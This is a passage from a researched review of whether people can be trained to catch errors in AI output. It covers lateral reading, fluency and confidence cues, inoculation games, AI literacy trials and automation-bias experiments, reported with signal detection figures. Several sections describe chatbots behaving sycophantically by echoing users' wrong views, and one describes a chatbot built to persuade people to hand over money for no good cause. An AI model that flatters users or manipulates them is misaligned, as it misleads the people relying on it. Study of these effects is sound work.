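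The short lesson did seem to make both trained groups in Germany search for more information, but more searching doesn't guarantee better judgement. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalysed data on people who searched the internet to evaluate news articles, and found that how they searched affected their trust in a false article more than whether they searched at all. Its attempts to steer people towards better searches through the design of the search page had limited success.

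Motivation probably matters too. *Closing the Motivation Gap* (2026) reports that incentives helped people verify images and spot misleading ones. But earlier evidence suggests that payment isn't always enough, since the freelancers who could earn $15 for each right answer still became more confident in wrong AI answers as they researched them. An employer can at least require overseers to check sources and give them time to do it, as the colleges did with their modules.

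### From judging websites to checking documents

Lateral reading wouldn't have helped with the original citation in the falls-prevention briefing, because the error was that the claim didn't match the document. A colleague who looked up the trial's authors would have learned that they were respectable and might have trusted the citation more.

Misdescribed court cases present the same difficulty. A published judgment is an excellent source for what a court decided, so researching its reputation won't reveal that a brief has misquoted it. Lateral reading, as Fendt and colleagues define it, mostly sets a text's content aside and relies on third parties' assessments. This saves time when a reader faces thousands of doubtful web pages, but it is the wrong method for checking what a particular page says.

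Some of the training probably carries over to checking AI work. Someone who has learned to leave a website to check it may also be quicker to open the sources behind an AI summary. The civics course taught students to find the original version of a claim or photograph, and the nutrition course had a module on judging evidence. Both are closer to what an overseer does than looking up a publisher is. But neither course tested whether students could tell when a respectable document didn't support a sentence citing it.

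The meta-analysis by Fendt and colleagues is evidence that people can learn to ask whether a source is reliable. It doesn't show whether they can learn to check that a source says what an AI system claims, because Fendt and colleagues left out studies that dealt only with assessing claims, and none of the studies they included used large language models. The software inspection experiments may be a better guide to this second skill, because their readers had to compare what a document said with what they needed from it.

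A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could give people AI-written paragraphs with real citations, along with the full cited documents, only half of which support the claims. They could then compare a group trained in lateral reading with one that had practised matching claims to passages. Including sources with good and poor reputations in both halves would show whether lateral readers accepted inaccurate citations of reputable sources or rejected accurate citations of less reputable ones.

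Until someone runs such a test, it seems sensible to spend most of the training time on matching claims to documents. Software can already do much of the work of confirming that a source exists. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and Hicks describes free tools from her organisation, the Free Law Project, that compare AI's legal work with real court records. To help overseers judge reliability, an employer can often give them a list of sources that specialists have already approved. But somebody still has to open the document and read the relevant passage, including any conditions that the AI system left out.

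## Why are fluent answers believed, and can people learn to distrust the wrong ones?

People tend to believe text that is easy to read, familiar, detailed or confidently worded, and a language model can write false statements that way. Making people more suspicious in general is fairly easy, but teaching them which sentences to distrust is much harder, and researchers still disagree about whether the best-known training games teach this.

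### Why ease feels like truth

Psychologists showed that fluency affects belief long before chatbots existed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites two of the experiments. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people short statements in colours that were easy or hard to read, and people judged the legible ones true more often. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repeating a false statement makes people more likely to believe it, even when it contradicts something they know. A repeated sentence is easier to take in, and people seem to take that ease as a sign of truth.

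Treating fluency as a sign of accuracy is often reasonable with human writers, because someone who can write a precise, orderly page about hip fractures has usually had to learn something about them. A language model can write an equally orderly page whether or not the content is right. *Honest Non-Signals* (Mishra, 2026) makes a similar argument about manners. A person who backs down after a challenge may have spotted a mistake, but a chatbot that does so may only be following a common pattern in its training data, in which an apology follows a complaint.

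### Explanations and links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separately tested two common features of AI answers, explanations and links to sources. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", supposedly a prototype AI system, and half of the answers were wrong. The answers included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but could not search for themselves.

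| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages. Two of the d' values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so participants' hunches tended to favour Theta's wrong answers. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

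Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. They mainly affected the threshold, c, which rose by 0.25. Links hardly changed the threshold but raised d' by almost half a point. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit for wrong answers, perhaps because people have less reason to look further when an answer seems complete.

The links would probably have helped more if more people had used them, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a link, they rejected 37% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, compared with 24% and 25% when they had links but didn't open them. Their d' was about 0.57 when they opened a link and roughly zero when they didn't. Participants chose when to click, so some of this gap may reflect who clicked and on which questions. Even after opening a link, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers,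 although the sources were real and relevant.

Several participants said that the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible. Participants were also more confident after accepting or rejecting a wrong answer with links than one with nothing attached (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale). Even irrelevant links could therefore make an AI system seem more credible.

Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil put the country's share of the continent's population at more than two-thirds, then gave figures of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose naturally and only on certain questions, so this comparison is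 less controlled than the one for links.

### Length, confidence and courtesy

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns each option a probability that users normally don't see. These probabilities are often a better guide to the model's reliability than its prose is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared them with the judgements of people who had read only the model's explanations. The models tested were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all now old.

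One way to measure discrimination with such ratings is to repeatedly pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and count how often the right one is rated higher. Guessing gives 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75 to 78%, and the readers scored 59 to 60%. Under the usual assumptions, d' is about 1 for the models and about 0.3 for the readers.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to write long or short explanations and to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Longer explanations made readers more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots give long explanations by default because people prefer them and developers train models on people's preferences. If so, training may encourage a style that makes people more likely to believe an answer without helping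 them judge whether it is right.

Readers believed confidently worded answers more and hesitant ones less, although the models hesitated because the researchers had told them to. A hedge is useful only if the system hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated such a system by keeping only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those ratings, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions didn't improve. Being able to spot a doubtful answer would still be useful to an overseer, who can reject it and send it to someone who knows the subject.

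A chatbot's politeness can also affect whether people accept its answers. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 120 students a hard quiz with help from a simulated chatbot that was wrong 30% of the time. Students whose chatbot used phrases such as "with respect" were *more* cautious about accepting its answers, and very slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.80 against 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These students also found the quiz more mentally demanding, so Pak and colleagues suggest that the unusual tone made them pay more attention. The polite and neutral chatbots were wrong equally often, so politeness did not indicate which answers to reject.

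Asking a chatbot follow-up questions is not much better. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then asked them to try again using follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, people ended with the same answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for feeling surer was that ChatGPT had repeated itself.

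### Cues worth learning

A contradiction is a good cue because it guarantees an error somewhere. In the falls-prevention briefing, the counts contradicted the comment on the rate of falls. But consistency is weak evidence that a text is correct, since the false sentence about sedatives contradicted nothing else in the briefing.

It is useful to ask whether someone could test a claim. One false answer in the quiz by Pak and colleagues credited the design of Hearst Castle in California to Giancarlo Fabbroni, described as a struggling Italian immigrant who died penniless before its completion. The architect was Julia Morgan. The biographical detail makes the story more convincing, but it also gives a checker a name to look up. A trained reader would treat such details as things to verify instead of reasons to believe the story. Vague praise for a programme's "strong track record" offers nothing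 to test, so the checker should ask for the figures or leave the claim out.

A system's past error rate on the same kind of task also helps a checker judge how likely a new answer is to be wrong. If past checks found errors in 20% of an AI system's statements about drug interactions and 1% of its dates, a checker with one hour should spend it on the drug interactions, however confident they sound. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which people in three fields found more of an AI system's errors when they were told where it tends to fail. The evidence is still thin. None of the studies in the review compared how closely people scrutinise different kinds of content, so they don't show whether people naturally look harder at the risky kinds.

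### Warnings

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. The warning applies to every answer, so it can't help people tell which ones are wrong. At best, it could make people more willing to reject answers in general, but it often doesn't.

In a randomised trial that Blanchard and colleagues review, Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The warning did not change how much diagnostic advice the students took. Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source in advance. This lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce how much particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced their reasoning.

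*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar result for chatbots that side with their users too readily. Labels about the AI, its sycophancy or the harm it can do changed what people thought of the AI, but did not reliably change how sure they were of being in the right after getting its advice. The largest effect on this certainty was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

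Stronger interventions can reduce over-reliance without improving judgement. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. The advice carried a permanent disclaimer, highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, or only implied the answer. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each method reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but the methods generally did not make reliance more appropriate. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after ignoring it when it was right.

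### Inoculation games

Training might succeed where a one-line warning fails. Misinformation researchers have tested one kind of training, called inoculation, on tens of thousands of people. Like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weakened form of manipulation so that they can recognise and resist the real thing.

The best-known example is Bad News, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. The player runs a fake-news operation and gains followers by using six techniques: discrediting opponents, playing on emotion, polarising groups, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. In the experiments, participants rate the reliability of headlines before and after playing.

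The early results looked strong. *Good News about Bad News*, by Basol and colleagues, compared players with a control group and reported an effect of 0.60 standard deviations on how they rated misinformation. But a player who learns to doubt every headline will also give false ones lower ratings. Higham and co-workers have pointed out that comparing the change for false headlines with the change for true ones does not fully solve this problem. In the first evaluation of Bad News, the true headlines had been widely reported, and participants rated them close to the top of the scale from the start. Players who had become more suspicious in general might still have had no doubts about those headlines, so the gap between true and false could have widened even if they had learned nothing about telling true headlines from false ones.

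Signal detection theory avoids this by treating each point on the rating scale as a possible threshold. For each threshold, researchers calculate the share of true headlines and the share of false ones rated at or above it. Together, these pairs of rates show how well a person tells true headlines from false ones, however suspicious they are in general.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the available experiments on Bad News this way. In all but two, players became more suspicious without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones. The exceptions were the first evaluation, with its famous true headlines, and a study by Iyengar and colleagues of 1,002 people in India. Players in the Indian study clearly improved, but everyone in it rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier to judge.

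Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested this with 150 Indian participants and the same headlines, but swapped the two sets for half the participants. Neither discrimination nor suspicion changed reliably. But each test included only two true headlines, and the sample was too small to rule out a very small benefit.

The table gives changes from before to after training, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

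| Experiment | Change in discrimination | Change towards suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| *Good News about Bad News*, players | 0.09 | 0.47* |
| Iyengar and colleagues | 0.45* | 0.15* |
| Seabrooke and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The inoculation researchers have replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and covered videos as well as games. They also used signal detection theory, and found that inoculation consistently helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. Both sides have a stake in the answer. Sander van der Linden, a co-author of the reply,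 also co-wrote the first evaluation of Bad News, and two of the three researchers behind the Indian experiment had written the critical reanalysis.

The two sides' findings on discrimination may be closer than they seem. In Seabrooke and colleagues' overview of past Bad News experiments, nearly all the changes in discrimination are positive, but most are below 0.2 and not individually significant. Pooling many small gains could easily produce a reliable average, but the improvement would still be small, and therefore less useful to an employer than to a platform with millions of users.

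The findings on suspicion are harder to reconcile, because suspicion rose in most of the experiments in the overview. Part of the rise may come from taking the test twice. In one experiment by Maertens and colleagues, players became much more suspicious (1.40), but people who never played also became more suspicious (0.55). An analysis that gives more weight to comparison groups, or includes more videos, could therefore find a smaller rise. This may not explain the whole disagreement. The safest reading for now is that inoculation helps people tell true news from false only slightly, if at all, and sometimes makes them doubt true news as well.

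### Practice on true and false examples

The game Bad News teaches people what manipulation looks like, but gives them little practice in recognising content that isn't manipulative. In *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added exercises in which players learned whether their judgements were right. Discernment improved, mainly because players got better at recognising real news.

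In the largest of these experiments, with 2,558 people, the game alone made players more suspicious (0.35) and did not improve discrimination (−0.05). With the feedback exercises, suspicion rose less than half as much (0.16) and discrimination improved slightly (0.06), so the feedback mainly limited the suspicion that the game caused. In a later experiment with 882 people, discrimination improved by 0.19 and suspicion fell a little.

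Practice with feedback doesn't always work. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) had people judge many true and false news items and told them whether each judgement was right. They compared this practice, with and without game elements, with the game Bad News and with no training. The overview by Seabrooke and colleagues reports no effect on people's ability to tell true news from false in this experiment, which had 282 participants. Telling people which headlines are false may not help much if the next false headline has different signs of being false, or none.

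That is an obstacle for AI oversight. Manipulative headlines often use outrage or conspiracy, so players have something to recognise, but someone who had mastered all six techniques would find none of them in the false sentence about sedatives. Even with misinformation, the benefit can be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, training people to think about accuracy helped them only with false statements that favoured delaying climate action, not with false statements on the other side or with true ones.

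### Training against bias in general

Another approach is to train the reader's habits of thought. Confirmation bias may have misled the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers, so a course that reduced this bias might help people check any kind of text.

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a single training session. Some participants played a computer game with practice and personal feedback, and others watched a video. The sessions covered six biases, including confirmation bias and anchoring (being swayed by a number one has just seen). The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The video reduced it by about 19% or more both times. The results are encouraging for one session, but a bias score measures how often people make a particular kind of mistake, not how well they tell sound claims from unsound ones.

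Participants in such experiments also know that they are being trained and tested. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) avoided this problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, a study of 290 graduate students on three professional programmes. Because of the timetable, some students were trained before working on a business case and others afterwards, and nobody told them that the training and the case were connected. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Students trained before the case were less likely to choose to go ahead, the inferior option, and their written answers suggested that they had tested their first idea in a less one-sided way.

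This is better evidence of transfer than most training studies offer, because the students applied the lesson without a reminder. But there was only one case, and the right decision was to hold back, so a student whom the training had only made more cautious would also have got it right. The written answers are evidence against that explanation, but a second case in which the data supported going ahead would have tested it directly.

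## Does training people about AI make them better at rejecting its errors?

AI literacy training teaches people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to judge their output. It is probably the first course an employer would consider buying for staff who oversee AI. In trials, it has changed how people behave with a chatbot, but there is little sign that it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. In one school trial, its clearest effect was that students rejected more right answers. Seeing an automated system fail seems to work better than being told that it can, but the benefit may be limited to the kind of failure people saw.

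### Doctors with 20 hours of training

In the longest course in these trials, 44 doctors in Pakistan spent 20 hours learning what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Qazi and colleagues tested them in the summer of 2025 for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag.

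Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations and use their ordinary reference sources. The researchers offered half of the doctors the unaltered recommendations and the other half a set with errors planted in three of the six.

Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given partly wrong recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

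These averages probably understate the harm each error did. If they cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, then the doctors in the flawed-advice group were right only about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the doctors who read the wrong advice may have done even worse.

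The trial therefore shows that doctors can take a fairly long course and still be misled. It can't show whether the course had an effect, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the aim as measuring the extent and patterns of automation bias, which doesn't require an untrained group. But an employer deciding whether to pay for a course needs a comparison with untrained doctors.

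The trial also had no group without AI advice, so we don't know whether the doctors would have done better without the partly wrong recommendations. It scored the doctors' diagnoses, not their decisions to accept or reject each recommendation, so we can't calculate d' or a threshold from the results.

Zwaan and colleagues have raised a different objection, that misleading information harms reasoning whatever its source. A wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also mislead a doctor. To show that the doctors deferred to the AI in particular, the trial would have needed another group that saw the same wrong suggestions under a human colleague's name.

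For patients, the distinction hardly matters, since the diagnosis is wrong either way. But it does matter for the choice of course. If people are misled because they trust machines too much, teaching them about machines might help. If any plausible suggestion would have misled them, they may get more from practice at forming their own view first and testing suggestions against evidence. (The researchers have since tried changing the doctors' working conditions instead of their knowledge: Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, report a randomised trial of small prompts to behave differently.)

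### More doubt about right answers too

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year students in Estonian schools to read one of two texts. The comparison text only introduced ChatGPT and its uses. The full text also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, described its limitations with screenshots of real errors, and gave advice on using it wisely. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the full text and 0.9 minutes on the comparison text.

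Participants then solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with a real answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use that answer. Four answers were right and four were wrong. The d' and c values in the table come from the published averages (a lower c means participants were more ready to reject answers).

| | Short text (17 students) | Full AI literacy text (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
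| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d' | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The students who read the full text rejected slightly more wrong answers, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected nearly twice as many right answers, a statistically significant difference. If a checker with these rates reviewed 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, the lesson would lead her to catch about 7 more errors and reject about 160 more right answers.

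Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains the result, because students who had simply become more suspicious should also have rejected many more wrong answers. The signal detection figures support part of that argument. With a d' of 0.73, a student strict enough to reject 36.8% of right answers should reject about 65% of wrong ones, but the trained students rejected only 51%. Either the text made their judgement worse or, more likely, the sample was too small to measure d' well, since the fall in d' is not much larger than its standard error. There is stronger evidence that the trained students had a lower threshold for rejecting answers.

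The wrong answers were also easy to expose. In one puzzle, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. In another, four children were aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's working listed one of them as 6, and 21 students accepted its answer. Reading about hallucinations evidently didn't lead most students to check the answer against the puzzle.

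Taking longer to decide didn't clearly help students reject wrong answers. Students who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. But students who took longer over right answers also rejected more of them (0.35), so taking longer may go with rejecting answers in general, whether they are right or wrong. Confused students may have taken longer and then decided to try the puzzle themselves.

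Students who rejected a wrong answer usually did not find the right one. They rejected wrong answers 69 times and then solved the puzzle correctly in 22 of those cases, or 32%. Picking at random from the four remaining options would have been right 25% of the time. An overseer who has to correct a doubtful answer alone may only replace the AI's error with another, so sending it to an expert is a better option when one is available.

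This trial was very small, and the researchers excluded five students, all from one group, for skimming the full text in less than 30 seconds. If anything, this should have made the training look more effective than it was.

Other short lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Morrill and Noetel (2023) in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice), so people must have become better at telling right advice from wrong. Puppart and Aru also describe an earlier experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021), in which a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI model performs worse on data unlike the data it learned from. Unlike a general warning that AI makes mistakes, this text at least told people where to be doubtful. Chiang and Yin later studied broader teaching for non-experts in *Exploring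 the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022).

Puppart and Aru suggest that the results may conflict partly because people trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. The content of the lessons may also matter. Their trial had 36 students, too few to overturn the more encouraging results. But if they had tested only wrong answers, they would have seen a small, inconclusive improvement and missed the larger effect.

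*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, found another sign of general resistance. US adults played the part of a language model in training for about 15 minutes. They predicted the next word, copied example answers, then chose between two acceptable answers to earn a reward. The game also showed how a model learns to persuade, for example through emotional appeals. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

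All 274 participants then talked to a persuasive chatbot, which asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without any good cause, or recommended hotels while promoting certain "featured" ones. People who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 65%). Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the request for a legitimate charity.

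Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance, but they also see signs of discernment. Among the people who agreed to pay, those who had played the game gave more to the charity than the comparison group ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). But these figures leave out everyone who refused, and the training affected who refused. No real money changed hands. Participants also didn't judge whether answers were right, so the experiment doesn't show whether playing the game would help an overseer catch errors.

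### Practice at questioning a chatbot

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop in France for pupils aged 13 to 15. After explanations of how language models work and fail, the pupils discussed faulty answers together. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked a further question.

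Two days later, 76 trained pupils and 40 untrained ones solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so they tended to produce poor answers, but nobody told the pupils this.

The trained pupils rejected 48.5% of the poor prompts and 25.6% of the good ones, while the untrained pupils rejected 33.3% and 20.8%. The average d', a measure of how well pupils told good prompts from poor ones, was 0.53 with training and 0.28 without it, but this difference could be due to chance. Telling good prompts from poor ones is a different skill from telling right answers from wrong ones.

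The pupils probably also became more willing to reject prompts. Response bias, measured as c and calculated from the group averages, was 0.35 with training and 0.62 without it. Clerc and colleagues report no difference in response bias, but they used another measure, β. The natural logarithm of β is c multiplied by d', so the trained group's lower c and higher d' nearly cancel out.

The results for answers are more relevant to oversight. Among pupils who kept the suggested prompt, the trained group's judgements of whether the chatbot was correct depended more on whether the prompt was good. This is the best sign from these trials that AI literacy training can improve people's judgement of output. But to protect the pupils' privacy, the researchers did not collect the conversations, so they used the type of prompt as a stand-in for the quality of the answer. A pupil who had learned that vague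 prompts get poor answers could have marked an answer down by looking only at the prompt. An overseer who receives a finished briefing may not have the prompt to judge by.

Trained pupils were also much more likely to ask a further question after using a poor prompt (59% against 28%), and they scored slightly higher on the science problems (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils more with acting on problems than with noticing them. If so, it addressed the failure to act on a noticed problem, which was the rarest of the three ways errors got past checkers in the studies of untrained people.

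Several things could have affected the comparison. The school's timetable decided which classes got the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils had the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues consider checking against outside sources important, but they left it out of the workshop. Pupils learned to manage a conversation with a chatbot, and an overseer can be good at that without opening the original document.

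How a person manages a conversation with a chatbot can still affect the evidence they get for checking its answers. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied what happens when users tell a chatbot their own view first. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their importance for survival in imaginary emergencies, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final ranking. The more wrong items people put in their first ranking, the more wrong items the chatbot recommended. When it repeated more of a person's errors, the person's final ranking tended to be worse.

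Everyone then watched a video about AI literacy that covered chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. Afterwards, one group learned general rules for writing clear prompts. The other learned ways to avoid being flattered, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking the chatbot to criticise their ideas, and requesting evidence.

After the training, the second group's chatbot was less likely to put items that a person had ranked wrongly in the same positions the person had chosen. The odds of this fell by about three-quarters relative to the first group. But the chatbot had followed the second group's order more closely before the training, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. The overall share of users' errors that the chatbot repeated did not change detectably, and neither group's final rankings improved.

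This trial compared two kinds of advice on prompting, so it can't show how AI literacy training compares with no training. It does suggest that better prompting has limits. Leaving the checker's opinion out of the question stops the chatbot from copying that opinion, but doesn't supply information the chatbot lacks. A colleague checking the falls-prevention briefing should ask "Do sedatives affect falls in older people?" instead of "Sedatives don't matter here, do they?", but they still have to look the answer up.

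### Seeing a system fail

Long before ChatGPT, engineers and psychologists were trying to train people out of automation bias, partly by letting trainees see the automation fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this idea in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by opening readings from tanks, flow meters and other parts of the system.

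The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During an hour of practice, the aid worked perfectly for one group but failed to report two of the ten faults for the other. Students in the second group had to record every fault they found, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit, so they knew about any they had missed.

The main test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last one.

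| | Only warned of failures | Had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The study in the first row makes the most direct comparison in this literature between telling people about failures and letting them experience some. Most of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. After that one failure, they did about as well as the students who had experienced failures in training. In a spacecraft or a hospital, though, the first failure may kill somebody, so it is better for people to experience it in training.

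The students who had experienced missed alarms also opened more readings while the aid reported no fault, about 19 a minute compared with 14 for the other students. Gathering more evidence can improve discrimination. But Bahner and colleagues don't report how often students wrongly suspected a fault or rejected a correct diagnosis, so we can't calculate d' or rule out that the students who had experienced missed alarms also became too suspicious. The groups were also very small.

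Learning about one kind of error did not make students more careful about the other. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault did not check its diagnoses any more thoroughly, and when it gave a wrong diagnosis, they followed it just as often. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not look more closely at the system when the aid was silent. The students seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, and lost trust only in the one that had failed.

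Bahner and colleagues conclude that trainees need to experience failures of every main function. For people who check AI text, this might mean that finding invented citations in training won't make them look for omissions or misleading percentages. A control-room simulation differs greatly from a policy briefing, and nobody in these experiments read AI-written text. Still, the narrow effect is a good reason for a course to cover every kind of error that overseers are likely to meet, rather than only the most striking one.

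Experience of failure also can't help people who look at the evidence and misread it. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had typically opened 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. Yet one in five of those who followed it did so after opening every reading needed to prove it wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three causes of such mistakes: checking too little, seeing contradictory information but discounting it, and looking at it without taking it in. More checking would fix only the first. The other two may require better knowledge of the system or, as with the caseworkers who abandoned answers they probably knew, more confidence in one's own judgment.

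Manzey and colleagues also found that failures affected people more strongly than reliable performance did, so even a short course could have a large effect by showing a few failures. But Puppart and Aru cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it was right. Training made up mostly of spectacular errors could produce overseers who reject good work.

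Researchers were pessimistic by 2010, when a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Even if training cannot prevent the bias entirely, the spacecraft experiments suggest that it can reduce at least some of the errors. The review's finding about experts is consistent with what later happened to the doctors in Pakistan.

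### Knowledge about AI and skill at checking it

Many courses measure success by asking participants how much they know about AI, but the trials suggest that their answers are a poor guide to how well they check its work. In Estonia, students who had read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but judged its answers no better. The players in the US game rated their own AI literacy higher than the comparison group did, but in the analysis by Fan and colleagues, those ratings did not predict who gave in to the chatbot. The French pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation (0.01) with their scores on the science problems.

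Some surveys and experiments have found that people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly. Puppart and Aru cite Horowitz and Kahn (2023), who found that people with more background knowledge of AI were less prone to both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite Jacobs and colleagues (2021), who found that clinicians "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment an AI system recommended than those who were "extremely familiar". The second finding mostly reflects how ready clinicians were to reject recommendations, since following one is a mistake only if it is wrong.

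People who know a lot about AI also tend to differ from other people in education, occupation and interest in technology. Any of these differences could make them better checkers, so teaching someone else the same facts may not make that person a better checker. An overseer who learns about next-word prediction can understand why a fluent sentence might be false, but still won't know from that whether a particular sentence is false.

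### Lectures, practice and failures

The trials differ so much that ranking teaching methods would be guesswork. The table lists what each trial can show about how well people tell correct AI output from incorrect output, and how readily they reject AI output.

| Trial | Training | Compared with | Discrimination | Readiness to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 20-hour course for 44 doctors | No untrained group | Effect unknown | Effect unknown |
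| Puppart and Aru | A few minutes' reading, 36 students | Shorter text | Lower (0.37 against 0.73), could be chance | Higher |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop with practice, 116 pupils | Classes without the workshop | Prompts: higher (0.53 against 0.28), could be chance. Answers: some improvement | Probably higher, for prompts |
| Fan and colleagues | 15-minute game, 274 adults | Video on AI history | Not measured | More resistance to good and bad requests |
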